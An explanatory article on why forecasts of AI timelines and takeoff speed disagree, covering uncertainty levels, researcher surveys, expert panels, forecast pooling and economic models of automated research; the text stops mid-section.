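# Disagreement among AI timeline and takeoff forecasts under deep uncertainty

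## Timelines, takeoff and the levels of uncertainty

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect. Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms publish timelines, many of them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. The predicted dates range from the next few years into the next century. Other forecasts concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long this period lasts, so a fast takeoff is a short one.

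Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan, so they need to know what kind of disagreement they face. Planners can use the standard method of weighting the consequences of each possible future by its probability if forecasters know those probabilities, but they need other methods if forecasters can only rank the futures by likelihood or list them.

### Dates and speeds

A forecaster may expect AI to reach human-level research ability late and then take off quickly, or to reach it early and then take off slowly. The date of far-superhuman AI is the date of human-level research ability plus the length of the takeoff. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match human researchers in 2030, but one expects a takeoff of 18 months and the other expects 15 years. Their dates for far-superhuman AI then differ by 13.5 years.

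The 18-month figure is an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains how the group estimates the takeoff period. The period starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of software engineering without people. Programming is a large part of AI research, so such a system shortens the work on later models. The period ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes "full speed", meaning that a laboratory keeps to its usual division of compute (chips, and the data centres and power that run them) and no regulation slows it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts that division at half for capability research and 5 percent for safety. A laboratory that pauses or cuts the share for capability research takes longer, so the figure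 depends on people's decisions as well as on uncertain technology.

Other forecasters choose different endpoints. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a US research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review describes a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which takeoff runs from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. But one of the model's main results covers an earlier period, from AI that speeds up research a little to AI that can fully replace human researchers. A forecast of a "three-year takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster names both endpoints.

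### Thresholds and targets

Timelines have the same problem with their single endpoint. These are the thresholds that come up most often:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".
- Full automation of labour: machines can do every human occupation. Sarma and colleagues treat economic deployment as a further requirement.
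- Automated Coder: AI that fully automates software engineering or, in the narrower wording of *Agreements Have a Clock*, machine learning engineering.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.
- Transformative AI: AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often turn this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

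Even these labels vary in meaning. The wording of HLMI above comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but Sarma and colleagues use the same term for machines that outperform people at every task, which is a much higher bar. A forecast can depend more on the threshold than on the forecaster. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour are 69 years apart.

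The thresholds refer to capability, deployment or societal transformation, and Sarma and colleagues blame much of the confusion in the field on mixing these three targets. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and the public use that capability in ordinary products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

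Forecasters also disagree about how far apart the three dates will fall. The standard example of a long lag is the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first adoption. The lag for AI could be shorter because cloud software reaches users almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Capable AI systems might shorten the lag further by helping with their own deployment. Electrification shows that long lags can happen, but it is weak evidence about how long this one will be.

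The relevant target depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, so security measures have to be planned around the first date. Education and labour policy can wait for evidence of the third.

Some of the disagreement goes away once forecasters agree on what they are forecasting, but better definitions will not settle the rest. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

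### Five levels of uncertainty

*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel in the *Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science*, divides uncertainty into five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The level depends on how much the analyst knows about the future world, the right model of the system in question, the outcomes, and the weight that the people concerned will put on those outcomes. The article deals with policy in general, and the AI examples below do not come from it.

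**Level 1 is a clear enough future.** The analyst admits some doubt but does not measure it, and at most checks whether small changes to the inputs alter the answer. One example is the computing power a finished data centre will supply next month.

**Level 2, alternate futures with probabilities.** Statistics can adequately describe the uncertainty, either as a forecast with a confidence interval or as several scenarios with a probability for each. An AI example is the longest time horizon that any system will reach next year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which Sarma and colleagues note was above the exponential trend. One result above the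 trend is consistent with a Level 2 forecast if it falls within the usual scatter around the trend line.

**Level 3, alternate futures with ranking.** The analyst can list possible futures as ranked scenarios, ordered by likelihood in words such as "very likely" and "likely", without numbers. Walker and colleagues mention three scenarios for air travel, each with its own assumption about economic growth. For AI, the three scenarios might be, from most to least likely, that investment in compute keeps growing at its present pace, slows, or collapses.

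At **Level 4, a multiplicity of futures**, the analyst can list plausible futures but cannot rank them. A takeoff of a few months, a takeoff of several decades and no takeoff at all would belong at this level if people with different models of AI research rank the three differently. If an analyst can rank only some pairs of futures, the uncertainty falls between Levels 3 and 4, and the scale has no step for it.

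At **Level 5, an unknown future**, the analyst knows only that something is missing. Any AI example has to be a placeholder for some effect of far-superhuman systems that nobody has yet thought of. Once someone has described such an effect and judged it plausible, it belongs on a Level 4 list.

Other works on deep uncertainty number the levels differently. *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (Walker, 2011), a farewell lecture at Delft, uses four. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the standard handbook, also uses four but divides the deepest into 4a and 4b.

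| What the analyst can state | Walker, 2011 | Walker and colleagues, 2013 | Marchau and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear enough future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Futures with probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Futures in order of likelihood, without probabilities | no step | 3 | no step |
| A few plausible futures, unranked | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Many plausible futures, unranked | 3 | 4 | 4a |
| Only that the future is unknown | 4 | 5 | 4b |

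Four AI scenarios that aren't ranked by likelihood are Level 4 on the 2013 scale but Level 3 on the 2019 scale. The 2013 scale suits a question about ranking because only it has a separate level for ranking.

### Deep uncertainty, and the two causes of Level 4

Levels 4 and 5 together make up deep uncertainty. The usual definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which calls uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision dispute, one or more of three things: the model of how the system's variables interact, the probability distributions for its key variables and parameters, and the value of the different outcomes. RAND's current page on the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts. The book borrowed the phrase from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow,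 but Frank Knight had already separated calculable risk from incalculable uncertainty in 1921.

Disagreements over AI forecasts can concern models, probabilities or values. Some forecasters ask when computing power will match an estimate of the brain's capacity, while others simulate what happens once AI systems contribute to AI research. These approaches rest on different accounts of what drives progress. People who use the second kind of model also disagree about probabilities, above all about how quickly AI can take over from human researchers. On Sarma and colleagues' reading of Davidson's model, whether one expects a gradual transition or a burst depends largely on that speed. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. This disagreement about values doesn't change the forecast, but it can block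 a decision just as effectively as a disagreement about models or probabilities.

Level 4 can arise because nobody knows how to rank the possible futures, either for lack of data or for lack of understanding of the mechanism. It can also arise because each party has a ranking and the rankings conflict. Someone who is confident of a takeoff within months is personally at Level 3, or even Level 2, and can plan accordingly, as can a colleague who is confident that it will take decades. A government that has to act on behalf of both is at Level 4.

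Walker and colleagues name both causes when they describe Level 4, but later in the article they assign "do not know" to Level 5 and "cannot agree" to Level 4. The first version fits AI better, because a forecaster who has no idea whether a fast or a slow takeoff is likelier can still describe both in detail, which is far from facing an unknown future.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. New data may resolve ignorance of the ranking, but conflicting rankings can survive any amount of shared data if the parties interpret it with different models. One way to tell ignorance from conflict is to ask forecasters separately and to word the question in more than one way. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. If a group's answers move that far with the wording, its members may not hold firm rankings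 at all, and some of what looks like conflict between them may be ignorance.

*An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* (Maier, Guillaume and colleagues, 2016) cites a variant of the definition, from Kwakkel and others in 2010, that covers an analyst who is not able "or willing" to rank the futures. Sarma and colleagues come close to this. They endorse no forecast and advise planners to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios instead of debating precise odds. That may be good advice, but refusing to rank the futures is a choice of method and doesn't show that ranking them is impossible.

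### Why Levels 2 and 3 usually rest on trends

Analysts usually use trends to get the probabilities at Level 2 and the ranking at Level 3. Walker and colleagues describe the typical Level 2 product as a trend-based forecast with a confidence interval, and the typical Level 3 product as a few trend-based scenarios that differ in what they assume about the driving forces. The analyst estimates a rate of change and a scatter from past data, then uses them to calculate a range for the future. This calculation assumes a stationary process, which Maier and colleagues explain as one whose statistical properties do not change over time.

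Walker gives an example from his years on a RAND project for the New York fire department. The team used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict, for each street alarm box in the Bronx, what share of alarms in 1970 would be building fires. They predicted less than 0.5 percent for one box and almost 32 percent for another three blocks away on the same street. The first box had no building fires that year, and the second had 25, of which 12 were serious. The department began to send fewer units to boxes like the first and more to boxes like the second. Walker points out that the policy depended on the pattern of alarms staying the same from year to year and would have worked badly if it had changed.

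AI measures grow, so their level is not stationary. Extrapolation instead requires a stable trend, in which the growth rate and the scatter around it stay constant. Suppose a measure doubles every twelve months, so that the forecast for *n* years ahead is 2ⁿ times today's value. If the doubling time falls to six months just after the forecaster publishes, the true value will be 4ⁿ times today's, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2ⁿ. That is a factor of two after one year, which a wide interval might cover, and about a thousand after ten years.

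Analysts can rank three investment scenarios by likelihood even if their estimate of the growth rate is somewhat wrong, as long as they can still judge which assumption about the driving forces is more likely. They can no longer judge this when the forces themselves change in kind, as they would in a takeoff, where AI systems take over the research that drives progress.

Forecasters can also state personal odds with no trend behind them. Such a forecast has a median and an interval, just as a Level 2 forecast does, so its format does not show which level it belongs to. Walker cites Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, as a warning. Greenspan told Congress in 2008 that he had found a flaw in a model he had trusted for 40 years because of considerable evidence. Walker concluded that Greenspan had used Level 2 methods on the deepest level of uncertainty.

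Different parts of a subject can also sit at different levels of uncertainty. Maier and colleagues observe that analysts usually combine approaches, assigning probabilities to some parts of a problem and describing a set of distinct plausible futures for others. The level of uncertainty in AI forecasts may likewise differ between the next year or two, the decades after that, and takeoff, so the evidence for each has to be assessed separately.

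## Surveys, expert panels and crowd forecasts

Many published timelines come from asking people for their judgement. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists by e-mail, as well as standing panels of specialists and users of forecasting websites. None of these groups has a long record of AI forecasts that have been proved right or wrong, so for now their answers are mainly evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree.

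### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team contacted researchers who had published at two conferences for the 2022 round and at six venues for the 2023 round. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, it wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and 15 percent took part. It paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on the dangers of AI.

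The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined strictly here as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents estimated when labour would be fully automated, by the same standard of quality and cost. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

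AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in earlier rounds.

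| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The expected wait for HLMI, measured from the year of each survey, has shrunk from 45 years to 18. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier within eight years, so it is a poor basis for any plan that depends on getting the decade right.

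The survey probably also reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less at these venues than they used to. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply than others, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner. A more representative sample might therefore give somewhat earlier dates. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. AI Impacts tells readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

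The surveys also covered takeoff, asking respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the probability that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions 2 years and 30 years later. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answers were 10 percent for 2 years and 60 percent for 30 years. Someone who held both median views would rank a takeoff of 2 to 30 years first, at 50 percent, followed closely by a longer one or none at 40 percent, with 10 percent for a takeoff of up to 2 years.

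In a differently worded question, AI Impacts described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. The two answers are compatible because they cover different periods and outcomes, but a reader who saw only the second would think the field takes a fast takeoff much more seriously.

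### How wording moves the dates

The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is surprising because the two questions come close to describing the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. The questionnaire told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the deployment requirement that Sarma and colleagues attach to full automation should not explain the later date. The groups did not differ systematically either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

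The way the questions were presented may explain part of the gap. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other group first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case may well give a later date for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause.

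The dates also shift with the question format, which ought to make no difference. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 or 90 percent, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years. In 2023 the 50 percent date was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the effect just as clear in the raw answers. The median respondent asked for a year put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away. Among those asked for a probability, the median chance was 30 percent at 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40 years. For full automation, the median answer was an even chance in 70 years when respondents were asked for a year, and a 10 percent chance in 50 years when they were asked for a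 probability.

Shifts this large between random groups suggest that at least some respondents had no firm view on early versus late arrival before being asked, so part of the spread in their answers reflects ignorance rather than disagreement.

The threshold set for AGI also affects the answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent of respondents said that AGI already exists, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that, with a lower threshold, researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as about when it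 will arrive.

### A standing panel and an open crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy organisations, and about 1,400 members of the public. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier geopolitical tournaments. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project in which the same people answer new sets of questions, called waves.

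*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's early results. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts are for much less progress than the heads of AI companies predict. The public forecast slower progress than the experts on 71 percent of the questions, according to Portfolio.

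The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

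LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI eventually arrives. If there is an 80 percent chance that AGI comes this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only at a later date, when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. These figures are approximate because the two medians, 80 percent and 2050, may come from different people. The 2042 date from AI Impacts does not assume arrival, so comparing it directly with LEAP's 2050 understates the gap between the two forecasts.

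An early wave of the LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose rapid progress. The institute at first presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and it corrected the text after readers objected.

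The correction matters for anyone who wants to rank the scenarios, because an expected vote share of 23 percent isn't necessarily a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. The two are equal if all the experts see a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that nobody could dispute it. But the expected share would also be 23 percent if the experts were all certain that the evidence would be mixed and that 23 percent of the panel would call progress rapid.

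Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus. Users enter a probability distribution for each question and can revise it at any time, and the site combines their entries into a running forecast. Grace and colleagues report that its median year for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. These forecasters are self-selected. They can also see the crowd's forecast and follow the same public debate, so 1,900 entries may amount to far fewer independent judgements.

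The most recent central dates are 2032 from Metaculus, 2042 from AI Impacts and 2050 or later from LEAP's experts. Each source uses a different threshold and a different population, so the dates alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the questions. Forecasts from specialists working individually or in small groups are no closer together. Grace and colleagues list medians of 2040 for one set of AI safety experts, 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 for the analyst Holden Karnofsky.

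### Spread within a forecast and spread between people

A median date hides two kinds of spread. One forecaster may be unsure whether AI will arrive in 5 years or in 50. Two forecasters may also each be fairly sure, but of different dates. The law of total variance separates the two. Pick a forecaster *i* at random, and draw an arrival date *T* from that person's distribution. Then

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *i*)] + Var(E[*T* | *i*]).

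The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within one person's forecast, and the second is the variance between people's mean dates. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts across all LEAP questions.

In the 2023 survey, too, the uncertainty within a typical forecast was roughly as large as the disagreement between respondents. Among people asked to name a year, the median answer was 5 years away for a 10 percent chance of HLMI and 50 years away for a 90 percent chance, a span of 45 years. For a 50 percent chance, the middle 70 percent of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years away, a span of 43 years. The two spans are not strictly comparable.

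Adamczewski combined the HLMI and full-automation questions to compare respondents' estimates of the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Answers to the full-automation question alone are polarised for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The HLMI answers vary widely but do not form two such clusters.

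The two question formats may explain some of that split. They cannot explain the range from 7 to 50 years, because everyone in that comparison answered the same question in the same format. That range is also about twice as wide as the 20-year difference that the format made to the median. So both causes of Level 4 are present in the surveys. Many respondents lack a firm ranking, and some disagreement would remain even with better wording.

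### Averaging opposed forecasts

The usual way to present such a group's forecasts is to average them. As an example, two invented forecasters, A and B, divide the future into the same three periods.

| | Before 2030 | 2030–2044 | 2045 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Average | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A thinks the earliest period is the most likely and the last is the least likely. B ranks the periods in the opposite order, so they disagree about which period in any pair is more likely. Each assigns a probability to every period and, if those probabilities are well grounded, is at Level 2. Averaging their forecasts gives every period nearly the same probability.

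A and B each have a ranking, but their rankings conflict, so as a pair they are at Level 4. A planner who saw only the bottom row might think they have no idea when AI will arrive, because two forecasters who both answered 30, 35 and 35 percent would produce the same row. New data might give those two forecasters a ranking, whereas A and B already have theirs.

The average of the two forecasts is itself a probability distribution, so it puts the planner back at Level 2 if everyone accepts the weights. Let A's forecast have weight *w* and B's have weight 1 − *w*. The chance of arrival before 2030 is then 10 + 40*w* percent, the chance for 2045 or later is 55 − 40*w* percent, and the chance for the middle period stays at 35 percent. The periods rank in B's order for any *w* below 0.5 and in A's order for any *w* above 0.625. If one official sets *w* at 0.45 and another sets it at 0.65, their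 pooled forecasts rank the three periods in opposite orders.

The result also depends on the pooling method. If the planner multiplies A's probability by B's for each period, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100, the pooled forecast becomes 26, 41 and 33 percent. The middle period now has a clear lead that neither A nor B gave it.

Adamczewski also had to choose how to combine forecasts, in his case real survey answers. Averaging the years would not work, because a few respondents gave dates so remote that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities instead and got 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation. Adamczewski merged the two questions and used the median respondent, which gave 2073. He had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean.

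LEAP's half-and-half result suggests more disagreement than there is between A and B. For arrival before 2030, the variance formula attributes 81 percent of the variation to A's and B's own uncertainty and only 19 percent to their disagreement, although they disagree on every ranking. For disagreement to account for half of the variation around an average of 50 percent, one forecaster would have to give about 15 percent and the other about 85. The comparison is loose because LEAP's figure covers many kinds of question, but disagreement on that scale could easily produce conflicting rankings.

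### Whether discussion narrows the gap

If two people disagree because each knows something the other does not, their views should move closer once they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, both times with the risk of catastrophe from AI as the main dispute.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). It ran for four months in four stages and offered incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters gave a median 0.38 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. After months of argument, the two medians still differed by a factor of about eight. The experts' median is imprecise, with a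 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 10 percent that just overlaps the superforecasters' interval at its low end.

The second was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 participants for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate moved far towards the other's.

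The participants then looked for near-term cruxes, questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best questions they found would, on average across its possible answers, narrow the gap by about 5 percent, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. When asked about severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. This question covered a wider range of harms as well as a longer period, so the two results are not directly comparable, but much of the groups' dispute still seems to be about timing.

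These are the closest there is to direct tests of whether shared information removes the disagreement, and in both, most of it remained. However, 22 participants is a small group, and people might find it easier to converge on arrival dates than on catastrophe.

### Whether results favour one camp

A track record could settle how much weight each side deserves, which discussion has failed to do. Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the domain experts had given it 8.6 percent.

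The outcome badly surprised both groups, but the experts had given it 3.7 times the probability that the other group had. A planner who had trusted the groups equally and judged them on this question alone would now put 79 percent of the weight on the experts. A shift of that size in either direction would be more than enough to settle the ranking of A and B.

LEAP's results so far are similar. Its fourth wave, on AI research and development, included forecasts of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The eighth wave added forecasts of METR's time horizon, so more of the panel's forecasts can be checked against measured results.

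The resolved questions thus favour people who expected faster progress, at least on benchmarks. These questions are few, and they overlap, since one improvement in how companies train models to reason could raise scores in mathematics and programming at once. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked a small group of specialists what the field should study, and validating partly unresolved forecasts was already among the top priorities.

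More results would help, but a good record over two or three years may not carry over to twenty. A forecaster can be right to expect fast progress on examinations and wrong about how soon machines will run a laboratory or wire a house. AI researchers also do not seem to derive their long-range dates from their short-range ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a task that is five years off cannot come 13 years closer. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023, while the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier.

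Waiting may not resolve the disagreement either. Suppose that AI has not arrived by 2030. A had given that outcome a 50 percent chance and B had given it 90 percent, so a planner who began with equal trust in them should now give A a weight of 36 percent and B 64 percent. Each forecaster's probabilities for the two remaining periods must also be scaled up, in the same proportions, to total 100 percent. A then gives 70 percent to 2030–2044 and 30 percent to later, while B gives 39 and 61. They still rank the two periods in opposite orders, and the weighted average is exactly 50–50, so the planner still cannot rank the periods even though B has been the better forecaster so far.

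Short-range results can show that a forecaster's probabilities are badly off and in which direction. They can also rule out a theory that implies a firm prediction about the next few years, such as a claim that current methods are about to stop improving. They cannot distinguish between two theories that imply the same probabilities for the next few years and differ only afterwards. This is largely true of rival views of takeoff, which differ most over what follows once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Until then, the only evidence for choosing between them is indirect, such as measurements of how much AI already speeds up research.

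## Models of AI development and takeoff

A quantitative model of takeoff uses equations to describe what happens once AI systems do AI research, so other people can check which assumptions produce a fast takeoff and which rule one out. Models that share equations but use different parameter values usually predict different dates. If the equations themselves differ, one model may produce a kind of future that the other cannot, whatever values it uses.

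### From brain comparisons to automated research

The oldest models estimate when enough computing power will exist. Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, and in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She counted algorithmic progress as extra compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050. Later modellers kept her combined measure of compute and algorithmic progress, called effective compute.

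Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps this kind of requirement but lets AI contribute to its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over one by one as effective compute grows. An important input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent of the tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. The smaller this gap is, the faster AI goes from helping with the research to doing all of it.

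With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With the newer data, the same equations give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### Feedback through the whole economy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, extended Davidson's approach into a model of the whole economy. Its paper *GATE* (2025) describes an imaginary planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and algorithms. Spending on hardware and research increases effective compute. Training larger systems raises the share of work tasks that AI can do, while running more copies supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. This raises output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more AI.

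Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that at their model's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI is able to do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. In the model, the economy still grew by 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, and growth became explosive around full automation.

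The near-term figures are much less credible. The default run shows growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times OpenAI's entire Stargate commitment. They take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but admit it could equally mean that the model leaves out something investors can see. In its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises against reading the outputs as precise predictions. Its documentation describes them as conditional forecasts that depend on the assumptions and are not the organisation's own view.

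GATE has its own version of Davidson's gap, and this parameter has the largest effect on whether automation comes abruptly or over decades. Another important parameter sets how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy. Users can change both parameters, but not the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Even in the version where investors fear that automation will stall partway, the actual path always ends at full automation.

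GATE also leaves out one fast takeoff scenario, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips or a booming economy. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could improve that fast in GATE only if the entire economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000 percent a year, so they treat a software explosion, as usually understood, as impossible in the model. The absence of a software explosion from GATE's results is therefore not evidence that one is unlikely.

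### When research feeds on itself

A software explosion needs a loop that runs through research instead of through the economy. Let *A* measure the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed to train a system of a given ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which

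d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return on extra effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as software improves.

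Now let AI do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

*A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β).

Improving software adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up the easy ideas, which slows progress down. The ratio *r* = λ/β shows which effect is larger. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, even without human bottlenecks. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doubling times are as follows.

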